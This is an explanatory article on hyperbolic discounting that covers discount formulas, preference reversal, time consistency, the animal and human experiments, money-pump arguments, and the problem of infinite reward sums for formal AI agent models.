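# Hyperbolic discounting: preference reversal, its use in economics, and the problem of infinite sums in formal agent models

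## Discount functions and time consistency

Hyperbolic discounting multiplies the value of a reward received after a delay t by 1/(1+κt), where κ (kappa) sets how steeply value falls. Value drops quickly at first and slowly later, so an extra day's delay matters much more for a reward due this week than for one due next year. Psychologists use the curve to describe how animals and people choose between a small reward soon and a larger one later. Economists use it, or similar curves, to model saving and procrastination, and it also appears in the mathematical theory of artificial agents. The usual alternative is exponential discounting, in which each extra day of waiting reduces value by the same proportion.

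The shape of a discount function affects whether people keep to their plans. A person who discounts hyperbolically can prefer the larger, later of two distant rewards, then switch to the smaller one when it comes close, without having learned anything new. Whether the curve alone explains that switch, or something else is also needed, depends on a few definitions that are easy to confuse.

### Why future rewards get less weight

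Economists proposed several explanations for how people weigh the present against the future before they had a formula for it. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces the subject to the Scottish economist John Rae, who asked in 1834 why some nations save more than others. Rae thought that the wish to leave something to one's heirs and the capacity for self-restraint encouraged saving, while the uncertainty of life (he observed that sailors and soldiers are spendthrifts) and the excitement of immediate pleasure discouraged it. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk later added that people imagine their future wants incompletely and overlook some of them entirely.

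Derek Parfit argued that caring less about distant rewards can be justified, because one's future self will share fewer of one's present hopes and ideals, and it need not be irrational to care less about someone to whom one is less closely connected. Frederick found no relation between people's discount rates for money and how stable they judged their own identity to be. Parfit's claim was about what is reasonable rather than how people behave, so this finding does not count against it.

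Frederick and colleagues distinguish time discounting from time preference. *Time discounting* covers any reason for caring less about a future consequence, including the risk that it never arrives. *Time preference* is more specifically the preference for utility now over the same utility later. Choices alone show only the combined effect of these reasons, so a discount curve fitted to them may mix impatience, distrust of the person who promised the money, and an expectation of being richer next year.

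### The discounted utility model

In 1937 the American economist Paul Samuelson folded all these motives into one number. In his discounted utility model, the value of a plan is the sum, over all periods, of the reward in that period times a weight for its delay:

V = D(0)·r₀ + D(1)·r₁ + D(2)·r₂ + ...

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one period from now, and so on. In economics, the reward is usually the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from what they consume in that period. The discount function D gives the weight for each delay, with D(0) = 1. If D(1) is 0.8, a plan that brings 10 units of reward now and 10 next period is worth 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18. Samuelson gave D the exponential form.

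*Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson wanted to measure utility on a scale where differences are meaningful, as they are on a thermometer. He imagined a person who receives a sum of money and spreads the spending over a period. If the person maximises the discounted sum of utility, and the discount rate and interest rate are known, an observer can infer the shape of the utility function from the pattern of spending. Discounting was a means to that measurement. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum, and he denied that his measure of utility had any connection with welfare.

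Economists adopted the model anyway. Frederick and colleagues attribute this to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula, and note that no body of evidence supported it. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans added to the model's standing by deriving it from a set of axioms, although he did not claim that the axioms were realistic either.

Adding up discounted rewards requires assumptions unrelated to the shape of the discount function D. The reward in one period must not depend on what happened in another, so having eaten Italian food last night cannot affect a person's choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight. A steady life and one with extreme highs and lows are equally good if their discounted totals match. The same discount function must also apply to every kind of reward, from bananas to holidays. If behaviour departs from the exponential model, the discount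 function is therefore only one possible reason.

### Exponential and hyperbolic weights

Exponential (or geometric) discounting sets D(t) = δ^t, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Hyperbolic discounting sets D(t) = 1/(1+κt). To compare them one needs the *discount rate*: the proportion by which a reward must grow to make up for one more period of waiting. A person is indifferent between a reward x at delay t and a reward y at delay t+1 when D(t)·x = D(t+1)·y, so the required growth is

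discount rate at t = D(t)/D(t+1) − 1.

For exponential weights this is δ^t/δ^(t+1) − 1 = 1/δ − 1. The delay t has dropped out, and the rate is the same for tomorrow as for a century from now. For hyperbolic weights it is

(1 + κ(t+1))/(1 + κt) − 1 = κ/(1+κt),

which starts at κ and falls towards zero as t grows. (In continuous time the rate is −D′(t)/D(t). That gives κ/(1+κt) again for the hyperbola and the constant −ln δ for the exponential.)

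With δ = 0.8 and κ = 0.25 the two functions agree exactly at delays 0 and 1, which makes it easy to see where they part:

| Delay t | Exponential weight (δ = 0.8) | Exponential rate | Hyperbolic weight (κ = 0.25) | Hyperbolic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 25% | 0.8 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.107 | 25% | 0.286 | 7.1% |
| 100 | 0.0000000002 | 25% | 0.038 | 0.96% |

The hyperbolic weight is less than three times the exponential weight at delay 10, but nearly 200 million times as large at delay 100. Unlike a hyperbolic discounter, an exponential discounter who is noticeably impatient from one period to the next must treat the far future as worth practically nothing.

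Several discount functions are called hyperbolic. The psychologist George Ainslie suggested 1/t in 1975, which is undefined at delay 0. Richard Herrnstein and James Mazur proposed the standard form, 1/(1+κt), in the 1980s. In 1992 George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec generalised it to (1+κt)^(−α), where the exponent α controls how fast the tail falls and α = 1 gives the standard form. Many authors, including Frederick and colleagues, also use "hyperbolic" for any discount function whose discount rate declines with delay. Evidence for hyperbolic discounting in this looser sense does not specifically support 1/(1+κt).

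### Time consistency, stationarity and time invariance

A person is *time consistent* if a plan that is best today is still best when its later steps come due. Two other properties often stand in for this one, and Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, sets out the differences. They are clearest with three questions put to the same person:

1. On day 0: would you rather have $100 today or $110 tomorrow?
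2. Also on day 0: would you rather have $100 on day 30 or $110 on day 31?
3. On day 30: would you rather have $100 today or $110 tomorrow?

*Stationarity* is agreement between the first answer and the second. The person's ranking does not change when both payments move back by the same amount, with the day of asking held fixed. *Time invariance* is agreement between the first answer and the third: the person applies the same rule on every day, measuring delays from whatever day it happens to be. Time consistency is agreement between the second answer and the third, because these concern the very same payments on the same calendar dates, ranked at two different times. (The names vary. Frederick and colleagues use "stationary discounting" for what Halevy calls time invariance.)

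Halevy's main theoretical result, that any two of the properties imply the third, follows almost immediately from this setup. If the first answer matches both the second and the third, those two must match each other, and the same reasoning covers the other combinations. But a person can have any one of the properties without the other two.

Hyperbolic discounting, as people normally use the term, satisfies time invariance but not stationarity. The weights depend on the delay from today, and the same rule applies every day. But the ranking of two payments can change when both are delayed by the same amount, so a person may later abandon an earlier plan.

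A person's preferences can also be stationary without being time-invariant or time-consistent. Suppose she values money in proportion to its amount and discounts exponentially on both Monday and Tuesday, but her daily discount factor falls from δ = 0.95 on Monday to δ = 0.8 on Tuesday because she is short of cash. On Monday she prefers $110 on day 31 to $100 on day 30, since 110 × 0.95 = 104.5. On Tuesday she prefers the $100, since 110 × 0.8 = 88.

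Preferences can be time consistent without having the other two properties when they are tied to particular dates. Someone who needs money for a trip on day 30 may prefer $100 on day 30 to $110 on day 31, yet be happy to wait from day 0 to day 1 for the extra $10. When day 30 arrives, she will still prefer the $100 that day. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example in which a person's preferences about when to drink wine violate stationarity, but she and her future self agree on whether to have wine on day 10. He finds time consistency somewhat intuitive, but sees no intuitive appeal in stationarity.

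The classic argument for exponential discounting starts with a person who follows the discounted utility model and is both time consistent and time invariant. Such a person is also stationary, meaning that if a reward y one period later just makes up for a reward x now, it must also do so at every other delay. The ratio D(t)/D(t+1) therefore cannot depend on t, so each weight is the same fraction δ of the one before, and D(t) = δ^t. Robert Strotz proved a result of this kind in 1955, and *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) extends it to agents that act step by step in an uncertain environment. Samuelson had already noticed the converse in 1937, in a passage that Fievet quotes. Under his equations, a person who discounts afresh from each new moment still spends exactly as planned at the start.

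Callender (2021) describes a view common in the sciences and philosophy, which he calls the Standard Model, that a rational person discounts future utility exponentially. Justifying this standard by time consistency also requires time invariance, which means using the same discount rule at twenty and at seventy. It is much less obvious that reason requires time invariance than that it requires time consistency. Without time invariance, almost any discount weights can be time consistent, as long as each weight is tied to a calendar date rather than to the delay from the present.

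### What a one-day experiment can show

The distinction matters in practice because subjects in many experiments answer only the first two questions. Frederick and colleagues note that the studies they cite for preference reversals found them within a single set of answers, in which subjects preferred $100 now to $110 tomorrow but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. These answers do not contradict each other. They are evidence of a broken plan only if we assume time invariance, which means that the same subjects would give the same answers thirty days later.

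Halevy tested it by asking all three questions. First-year students at the University of British Columbia chose between $100 at once and various sums, from $99 to $110, a week later. In the same session they made the same choices with everything moved back four weeks. Four weeks later they came back and chose again between money at once and money in a week. The payments were real, though only a few students in each class, drawn by lot, received the larger stakes. For each student Halevy recorded the delayed sum at which they became willing to wait, and then compared the three sums. The 117 students in his main experiment divided as follows:

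| Properties the choices satisfied | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 35% |
| Stationarity only | 25 | 21% |
| Time consistency only | 15 | 13% |
| Time invariance only | 12 | 10% |
| None | 24 | 21% |

A researcher with data from only the first session would have misclassified 40 of the 117 students. They would have counted the 25 in the second row as time consistent when they were not, and the 15 in the third row as inconsistent although they kept to their plans. The hyperbolic account predicts time invariance without the other two properties. This was the rarest of the five patterns, and only 3 of the 12 students who showed it were biased towards the present.

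Some of this could be noise, since a student whose answers differ by a dollar fails a strict test of equality. Halevy therefore repeated the count allowing a one-dollar difference, and 38 of the 117 would still have been misjudged. A shortage of cash is a likelier complication. About a third of the students whose answers changed between sessions had taken the immediate $100 every time in one of the two, as one would expect of someone who was out of money that week. Their impatience may have depended more on how much money they had than on how they weigh the future. Either way, the experiment is a good reason to ask whether the experimenters behind any reported reversal observed a change of mind or inferred one.

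### Agents, policies and infinite sums

The same ideas apply to artificial agents. In Lattimore and Hutter's setting, an *agent* chooses an action at each step, and the *environment*, a process that may be partly random, returns an observation and a reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action from the whole history so far, and its value is the expected weighted sum of its rewards. A *universal agent* is an idealised agent meant to act well in any environment that a computer program could simulate; the best known is Hutter's AIXI, which considers all such environments at once and treats simpler ones as more likely. An agent's discounting is time consistent if, in every environment, the policies that are best by the weights it uses today are also best by the weights it uses later.

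Such an agent has no fixed lifespan, so its sum of weighted rewards may have infinitely many terms. An infinite sum is finite when its running total approaches a fixed number. With δ = 0.8, the running total of the exponential weights goes 1, 1.8, 2.44, 2.952 and so on, approaching a limit of 5 (in general, 1/(1−δ)). Weights with a finite total are called *summable*. Lattimore and Hutter let each reward lie between 0 and 1, so under these weights every policy has a value of at most 5, and any two policies can be compared. Hyperbolic weights shrink too slowly to be summable, and their running total grows without limit.

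## How hyperbolic discounting makes preferences reverse

A preference reversal can occur with only two rewards, so the infinite sum causes no trouble here. A few lines of algebra show when, if ever, the agent switches to the smaller, sooner reward.

### The switching delay

Let a smaller reward A arrive after a delay D, and a larger reward B arrive τ (tau) later, at delay D+τ. A hyperbolic discounter values them at

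A/(1+κD) and B/(1+κ(D+τ)).

As the days pass, D shrinks while τ stays the same. Setting the two values equal gives B(1+κD) = A(1+κD) + Aκτ, and solving for D gives the *switching delay*:

D* = Aτ/(B−A) − 1/κ.

The person prefers B while A is further off than D*, and prefers A once it is closer than that.

Suppose the choice is between $100 and $110 one day later, and κ is 0.2 per day. Then D* = 10 − 5 = 5 days.

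| Days until the $100 | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.3 | 15.3 | $110 |
| 10 | 33.3 | 34.4 | $110 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | neither |
| 1 | 83.3 | 78.6 | $100 |
| 0 | 100 | 91.7 | $100 |

The falling discount rate explains the pattern. Waiting the extra day earns 10%. This person's discount rate, κ/(1+κt), is about 3% at a delay of 30 days, 10% at five days and 20% at zero. She is willing to wait whenever her rate is below 10%.

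A reversal occurs only if D* is positive, which requires κτ to be greater than (B−A)/A, the proportional gain from waiting. If the later payment were $130, D* would be negative and she would wait even when the $100 was available immediately. Someone with κ = 0.05 would also wait if offered the original pair. If the later payment were only $101, she would switch 95 days before the $100 was due. Hyperbolic discounters therefore reverse their preference only when the gain from waiting is large enough for them to prefer the later payment in advance, but too small for them to wait once the earlier payment is available.

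*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives an example with a steeper curve, in which an artificial agent with κ = 1 per day can have 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. On Monday the two are worth 8 and 10 to the agent, so it plans to wait for the 30. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it takes the 16. The formula puts the switch at 16/14 − 1, or one seventh of a day, which is about three and a half hours before the first payment.

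Exponential discounting never reverses a preference. It gives the two rewards values of Aδ^D and Bδ^(D+τ), and the ratio of the second to the first is (B/A)δ^τ, which does not depend on D. For example, an exponential discounter with δ = 1/1.2 is exactly as impatient over the first day as the hyperbolic discounter in the table. When the $100 is available immediately, she too values the payments at $100 and $91.70. When it is 30 days away, she values them at 42 cents and 39 cents. Because she discounts so steeply, she prefers the smaller payment at both distances, and she takes it as planned.

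Nor does the reversal depend on the exact form 1/(1+κt). With the generalised weights (1+κt)^(−α), the same steps give

D* = τ/((B/A)^(1/α) − 1) − 1/κ.

With α = 1.1 and the other numbers unchanged, the switch moves from 5 days to about 6, and with α = 2 it moves to about 15. With α = 0.5 the curve falls so gently at first that D* is slightly negative, and she always takes the $110. She would still reverse on other pairs, such as $100 or $105, because the discount rate falls with delay for any positive α.

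The reversal assumes time invariance, which Halevy's students often lacked. Prelec (2004) notes that the person must measure delays from the new date when the next decision arrives. If she kept using the weights from day 0, she would still value the payments at 14.3 and 15.3 on day 30, and would wait for the $110.

### From Strotz to Ainslie

Early economists knew that people neglect the future. Ainslie (1975), in *Specious Reward*, recalls that John Stuart Mill called this improvidence and Böhm-Bawerk called it a defect of will. A weak will might explain why someone takes $100 today instead of waiting for a larger sum, but not why the same person preferred to wait a month ago.

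Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who is free to reconsider a spending plan will keep to it when everything turns out as expected. He concluded that she generally will not if the weight she gives to a date depends on how far off it is, and that exponential discounting is the only exception.

Strotz suspected that most people are born with a discount curve that overvalues the near future, and he cited everyday examples. People resolve to start saving next month, after satisfying some current desires. Car dealers advertise that nothing is due for two months. The United States Army offered volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted, which would appeal to someone who wanted the security of army life but not immediately. Strotz considered another possible explanation, that recruits need time to put their affairs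 in order, but replied that they could do this before enlisting. These examples are suggestive, but Strotz provided no measurements and gave no equation for his bowed curve.

The equation came from research on pigeons. In 1961 Richard Herrnstein reported that animals with two sources of food divide their responses in proportion to how much food each source provides, which is known as the *matching law*. Chung and Herrnstein (1967), in *Choice and delay of reinforcement*, extended it to delay. They trained pigeons to peck two keys that delivered food on equal, irregular schedules, and then delayed the food by various lengths of time. Each key's share of the pecks matched its share of immediacy, defined as one divided by the delay. By this rule, a bird facing delays of 8 and 16 seconds should peck the first key twice as often as the second. Later researchers reanalysed the data and found that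 the match was less exact than it first appeared, because the birds' preference for the shorter delay also grew with the absolute size of the delays, whereas under the rule only their ratio should matter.

Ainslie applied this rule, which describes how animals spread their effort over time, to a single choice between two rewards. If value is inversely proportional to delay, A is worth A/D and B is worth B/(D+τ), and the two are equal at D = Aτ/(B−A), which is 10 days for the $100 and $110. The −1/κ in the switching-delay formula comes from the 1 in the denominator of the standard hyperbola.

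Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, treats impulsiveness as another name for preference reversal, so explaining it does not require a separate faculty that overpowers the person's judgement. He also predicts from the hyperbolic curve that people and animals will sometimes act only to prevent their own later choice, and that they will be more patient when they choose for a whole series of occasions at once.

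Miller and Yampolskiy's numbers illustrate the prediction about series. Suppose the agent faces the same choice two weeks running and must choose for both weeks together on the first Tuesday. The smaller rewards are worth 16 now and 16/8 = 2 for next week, or 18 in all. The larger ones are worth 15 and 30/9 = 3.33, or 18.33 in all. An agent that would have taken the 16 in a single choice therefore prefers to wait both times. Bundling identical choices does not change an exponential discounter's preference between the two rewards, because the ratio of their discounted values is the same every week.

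Ainslie thinks people bundle choices without any outside arrangement, by treating today's choice as a test case for later ones. Someone who expects that giving in today means giving in every week has the whole series at stake. He regards this as the basis of willpower, but acknowledges that researchers have studied it less than his other predictions.

### Is a reversal irrational?

One argument that hyperbolic discounting is irrational is that a trader who knows a person's discount function could profit from her preference reversal. Suppose that on day 0 she holds a promise of $100 on day 30, which is worth 14.3 to her. The trader offers to exchange it for a promise of $110 on day 31, which is worth 15.3. If she values money in proportion to its amount, she will pay up to 99 cents for the exchange, and the trader charges 50 cents. On day 30, the promise of $110 the next day is worth only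 $91.70 to her, so she accepts when the trader offers $100 immediately in return for the promise and a $5 fee. She ends up with the $100 she would have received on day 30 anyway, minus $5.50 in fees. She might refuse to deal with this trader again, but others could make the same offers.

The weak point in the argument is its assumption that she does not foresee the second trade. If she knows on day 0 that she will trade back on day 30, she also knows that the first trade will leave her with $100 less two fees instead of $110. Refusing will get her the full $100, so she refuses. Strotz called this *consistent planning*, which means choosing the best plan among those that one will actually follow. It protects her from the trader but does not get her the $110, which she still prefers on day 0.

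She can do better if she can bind herself. On day 0 she would pay up to 99 cents to exchange the $100 for a promise of $110 that she cannot sell. The trader may still earn a fee, but she gets something for it. She will regret the arrangement on day 30, which Strotz says is to be expected, because otherwise she would have had no reason to make it. He took his own academic salary in twelve monthly payments rather than nine, although he could have used the interest. David Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) gives other examples of ways to bind oneself, such as pension plans with penalties for early withdrawal, and houses, which are slow and costly to sell. Some pigeons can learn to bind themselves too. In Ainslie's *Impulse control in pigeons* (1974), three of ten birds consistently pecked a key whose only effect was to remove a tempting smaller reward before it became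 available.

Neither defence always works. Refusing the first exchange helps someone who starts with the $100. Someone who starts with the promise of $110 has no first exchange to refuse, and on day 30 she will pay to give the promise up unless she has bound herself beforehand. But binding herself also limits her later choices. Strotz thought that people bind themselves less than one might expect because they are unsure about their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep their options open.

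Philosophers have examined the foresight reply most closely for *cyclic* preferences. Someone with such preferences prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so a trader can lead her around the circle for a fee at each step. In *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz construct a series of trades that exploits her even though she looks ahead. They assume only that she stays rational, and trusts herself to stay rational, at points she could reach by rational moves. This is a serious problem for cyclic preferences, but it does not carry over directly to hyperbolic discounting, because on any given day a hyperbolic discounter ranks all the dated payments in a consistent order. The circle appears only when one combines her rankings from different days.

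It is also disputed whether being exploitable proves that someone is irrational. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz considers a *resolute* chooser, who carries out a plan because she adopted it, even if she would now prefer something else. A trader cannot exploit her. But Rabinowicz argues that rationality does not require resoluteness, because rationality applies to each action separately, not to the whole sequence. Strotz had similarly held that it is not rational to follow yesterday's plan merely because it was best yesterday. He saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person's conflict with her later self, provided she takes it into account. On this view, the woman who pays $5.50 for nothing makes her mistake on day 0, when she fails to predict what she will do on day 30.

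Miller and Yampolskiy defend preference reversal as rational under the definition economists use, which requires an agent to be able to rank any two options, to rank them without cycles and to choose what it ranks highest. An agent can meet these requirements on both Monday and Tuesday, even if its rankings change in between. They compare this to a disagreement between two people, who can both be rational. The defence is sound under that definition, but the definition only covers preferences at a single time. Someone who thinks rationality also requires consistent preferences over time will consider it incomplete.

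In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue that a fully forward-looking person must be time inconsistent. Such a person cares about her overall well-being on each future day, which depends partly on her well-being on the days after it. Suppose she gives a weight of 0.4 to tomorrow's well-being and 0.16 to that of the day after. A pleasure tomorrow then has a weight of 0.4. A pleasure on the day after has a direct weight of 0.16, plus 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 because it also adds to tomorrow's well-being with a weight of 0.4, for a total of 0.32. The first day of delay therefore cuts a pleasure's value by 60%, and the second by only 20%. Her discount rate falls with delay, as a hyperbolic discounter's does, but the cause is concern for her future selves rather than weakness of will.

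If the reversal is not a mistake, it is unclear which of the person's preferences a helper should respect. Strotz compared the problem to a family in which the oldest brother controls the income from an estate but dies within the year, leaving control to the next brother, who has his own favourites. He doubted that there was a neutral way to say what the family wants. He suggested trusting people's plans for dividing their money among future years, as long as the plans start a couple of years from now, and worrying about decisions that bring pleasure soon but have drawbacks later.

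## What experiments on animals and people found

Psychologists first tested these predictions on pigeons, which will make the same choice many times for real food. Studies of people first asked about imaginary sums of money and later used real payments, snacks and tedious work. The results depend a good deal on whether researchers asked all their questions on one day or asked the same people again when the dates in the questions arrived.

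### Pigeons

In 1972 Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green offered pigeons a choice between two seconds of access to grain immediately and four seconds of access after a four-second wait. The birds always took the smaller amount. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice between two keys, each followed by a pause of the same length. After the pause, one key led to the same two options, and the other led only to the larger, later reward. The birds chose the first key when the pause was short, and went on to take the smaller reward, but they chose the second key when the pause was long.

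Like Ainslie's pigeons, these birds acted to prevent a choice they would otherwise have made, so the reversal is more than an inconsistency between two choices. Any curve with a falling discount rate predicts the same behaviour, so the experiment does not show that discounting follows 1/(1+κt) in particular.

James Mazur devised a procedure in 1987 that tests the shape of the curve. As *Local analysis of behaviour in the adjusting-delay task* describes it, the animal chooses repeatedly between one reward after a fixed delay and another, typically larger, after a delay that changes with the animal's choices until it is indifferent between the two. Suppose the smaller reward A comes after the fixed delay D, and the animal is indifferent when the larger reward B comes after a delay E. For a hyperbolic discounter, A/(1+κD) then equals B/(1+κE), which gives

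E = (B/A)·D + (B/A − 1)/κ.

For an exponential discounter, Aδ^D equals Bδ^E, which gives

E = D + ln(B/A)/(−ln δ).

Both equations describe straight lines, but with different slopes. For each second added to the delay before the smaller reward, an exponential discounter will accept one more second before the larger reward, and a hyperbolic discounter will accept B/A more seconds. Suppose the larger reward is three times the smaller and κ is 1 per second. The hyperbolic discounter will wait up to 2 seconds for the larger reward if the smaller is immediate, and up to 32 seconds if the smaller is 10 seconds away. An exponential discounter who also waits up to 2 seconds when the smaller reward is immediate will wait only 12 when it is 10 seconds away. Ainslie's original rule, with value proportional to 1/t, gives the same slope as the standard hyperbola, but its line passes through the origin,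 so an animal that followed it would never wait when the smaller reward was immediate.

Mazur's pigeon data gave lines with a slope above 1 and an intercept above zero, as the standard hyperbola predicts. The slope also matters for preference reversals because the equation for E is the switching-delay formula rearranged. If the slope is above 1, adding the same delay to two equally attractive rewards makes the larger one preferable.

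In *Tradeoffs among delay, rate, and amount of reinforcement*, Mazur had pigeons choose between a single delayed reward and food that arrived at varying intervals, and a hyperbolic equation again described the indifference points well. In a second experiment he adjusted the amount of food instead of the delay, and delay had similar effects. Other researchers used both procedures to estimate κ for the same pigeons and found no systematic difference, which suggests that κ is a feature of the bird rather than the task.

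Economists later cited such findings in support of hyperbolic discounting in people, but that claim needs evidence from people. Rubinstein, in *"Economics and Psychology"?*, calls the connection "rather tenuous", since we do not usually think that an animal understands its choice as a person does. Pigeons also learn about delays of a few seconds by experiencing them, whereas a person asked about next year has only a description.

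### One-day questions about money

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people to imagine they had won $15 and to name the larger sum that would make waiting just as attractive. *Exponential discounting anomalies* gives the median answers for one set of delays: $30 for three months, $60 for a year and $100 for three years. With continuous compounding, these imply annual discount rates falling from 277% to 139% to 63%. For another set of delays, the medians were $20 for one month, $50 for a year and $100 for ten years, which imply rates of 345%, 120% and 19%.

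An exponential discounter would have shown the same rate at every delay. But the prizes were imaginary, and the longer delays were also longer intervals, whose length may itself affect people's answers. The rates were also unusually high. *Individual Discount Rates*, a meta-analysis of experiments, puts the mean annual rate at 33% after correcting for a tendency to publish intuitive results. It also finds that people are less patient about health than about money, contrary to the discounted utility model's assumption that one discount function covers every kind of reward.

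A more direct test for reversals keeps the interval between the two rewards fixed and adds the same delay to both. Leonard Green, Nathanael Fristoe and Joel Myerson did this in 1994 with hypothetical sums of money, and found that people shifted towards the larger, later reward as the added delay grew. A year later, Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein reported that 34 of their 36 subjects switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as the delays to both grew shorter.

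Ainslie wrote in 1991 that most adults say they would rather have $50 at once than $100 in two years, but almost no one prefers $50 in four years to $100 in six. Under hyperbolic discounting, preference between these payments switches when the $50 is 2 − 1/κ years away. Anyone with κ above 0.5 per year would therefore take the immediate $50, but no hyperbolic discounter would choose the $50 when it is four years away, however large κ is.

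Other models predict the same pattern, as *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) points out. The best known is *beta-delta* (or quasi-hyperbolic) discounting, which gives successive periods the weights 1, βδ, βδ² and so on. It discounts exponentially by δ per period and reduces the value of everything after the present by an additional factor, β. A β below 1 represents *present bias*, extra weight on immediate rewards. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.8 per year, $100 in two years is worth $44.80, so the person takes $50 now. If the $50 is four years away and the $100 is six years away, they are worth $14.30 and $18.40, so she prefers the $100. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* also derives the reversal from a model in which people's patience varies randomly over time.

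Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) looked for departures from exponential discounting in a much broader sample than the usual students, asking hypothetical questions of more than 13,000 people in 61 countries. They found departures across the whole sample, and more of them where economic conditions were worse. The survey is good evidence that the pattern is not limited to rich countries. Because each person answered only once, it cannot show how many would abandon a plan.

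### Which curve fits best

Thaler's medians illustrate how the candidate curves differ. In the table below, the exponential and standard hyperbolic curves match the three-month answer exactly. The other two curves have a second parameter, so they also match the one-year answer. Each curve's remaining figures are predictions.

| Curve (parameters per year) | 3 months | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
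| Median answer | $30 | $60 | $100 |
| Exponential (δ = 0.0625) | $30 | $240 | $61,440 |
| Standard hyperbola (κ = 4) | $30 | $75 | $195 |
| Beta-delta (β = 0.63, δ = 0.40) | $30 | $60 | $381 |
| Generalised hyperbola (κ = 8, α = 0.63) | $30 | $60 | $114 |

The exponential curve is off by a factor of more than 600 at three years. The standard hyperbola is much closer but still predicts too much impatience, because the discount rate in these answers falls faster than κ/(1+κt). The beta-delta model also predicts too much impatience, because it is exponential after the initial drop. The generalised hyperbola fits best, with an exponent below 1. Green and Myerson have fitted a curve of this form to many sets of human choices, and they also usually find exponents below 1.

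A curve with two parameters will always fit at least as well as a simpler curve that it contains, so the match at one year is no evidence for the generalised hyperbola. The only evidence for it is the three-year prediction, and three medians from imaginary prizes are very little data. However, *Exponential discounting anomalies* notes that, across studies, the discount factor no longer varies with the horizon once studies with horizons of a year or less are excluded. If that is right, nearly all of the fall in the discount rate happens within the first year, which fits beta-delta better than either hyperbola. But those studies differ in many ways besides their horizons.

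Delaying both rewards a little can help distinguish beta-delta from hyperbolic discounting. A beta-delta discounter reverses a preference only when the smaller reward is immediate, while a hyperbolic discounter can do so when both are still some way off. Many economists add a delay of between a day and a week to every payment in an experiment, so that the earlier payment is no more certain or convenient than the later one. Halevy judges the results of such experiments inconclusive, and usually consistent with both exponential and beta-delta discounting. This is expected, because β has no effect on the choice without an immediate payment. Under hyperbolic discounting, the discount rate should still decline somewhat, but the decline may be too small to detect over short delays.

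Group data can also produce a hyperbolic shape when no individual has one. Suppose half of a group discounts exponentially with δ = 0.9 and the other half with δ = 0.5. The group's average weight is 0.7 at delay 1 and 0.175 at delay 10, whereas an exponential curve with the same weight at delay 1 would fall to 0.028 at delay 10. The average curve's discount rate falls with delay, although no member of the group would reverse a preference. Researchers therefore need to fit curves to each person separately or allow for a mixture of types. Maribeth Coller, Glenn Harrison and Elisabet Rutström allowed for a mixture in 2012, and Halevy reports that beta-delta discounting accounted for 41% of the choices in their data.

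Even if a hyperbolic curve fits one person's choices very well, it predicts that she will change her mind only if her preferences are also time invariant. Researchers can check this only by asking her again later.

### Asking the same people again

Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack for the following week. When the researchers brought the snacks, they let the workers choose again, and many who had picked something healthy now took something unhealthy. The researchers saw this change of mind happen, but it need not come from a discount curve, because hunger also affected the choices and people may misjudge a week ahead how hungry they will be.

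Halevy found much less of a pattern with money. On average, his 117 students wanted $103.68 in a week instead of $100 at once. In the same session, they wanted $104.21 in five weeks instead of $100 in four, so the extra delay made them, if anything, slightly less patient, the opposite of what a hyperbola predicts. At a second session four weeks later, they wanted $104.92 in a week instead of $100 at once. The averages changed most clearly between the two sessions, with the students less willing to wait a week at the second.

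Of the 61 students whose choices were inconsistent over time, 37 became less patient as the payments came near and 24 became more patient. A split that uneven could easily arise by chance if the two directions were equally common. The students also demanded a larger proportional reward for waiting when the sums were small, about 5.9% for $10 against 3.7% for $100. A discount function alone cannot explain that difference, because it applies the same weight to both amounts.

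The students might have looked too consistent because they knew from the start that they would choose again and that a coin toss would decide which set of choices counted. They could therefore reduce their risk by choosing the same way twice. Halevy ran a second experiment with 59 students who knew only that there would be another session, and paid them according to what they chose there. Of these students, 42% were time consistent, compared with 48% in the main experiment, so this hedging explains little of the consistency.

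The one-day answers partly predicted later behaviour. In the main experiment, 62% of the students whose first-day answers were stationary were later time consistent, compared with 29% of the others. In the second experiment, the figures were 65% and 12%. A one-day test is thus a reasonable clue to who will keep to a plan, although it misclassified many students. Economists who made the same three-way comparison with 240 participants, in sessions two months apart, concluded that neither the one-day test nor the repeated one is enough to identify hyperbolic discounting among people short of cash.

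Halevy's low count of present-biased students is similar to some earlier results. Among the earlier experiments he reviews, the share of people whose impatience fell with delay was 17% in one by James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger, 28% in a survey by Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin, and 54% in one by Thomas Epper, Helga Fehr-Duda and Adrian Bruhin. Some of this spread is unavoidable because a person's discount curve produces reversals only for certain pairs of rewards, and the experimenters offered different pairs.

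Choices about payment dates might not reveal a strong preference for immediate pleasure, because someone who receives $100 today need not spend it today. *Working Over Time*, by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, compared decisions about money with decisions about work. Subjects divided tedious tasks between two dates, first in advance and then again when the earlier date arrived. Their choices about money showed very limited inconsistency, but their choices about effort showed considerably more present bias.

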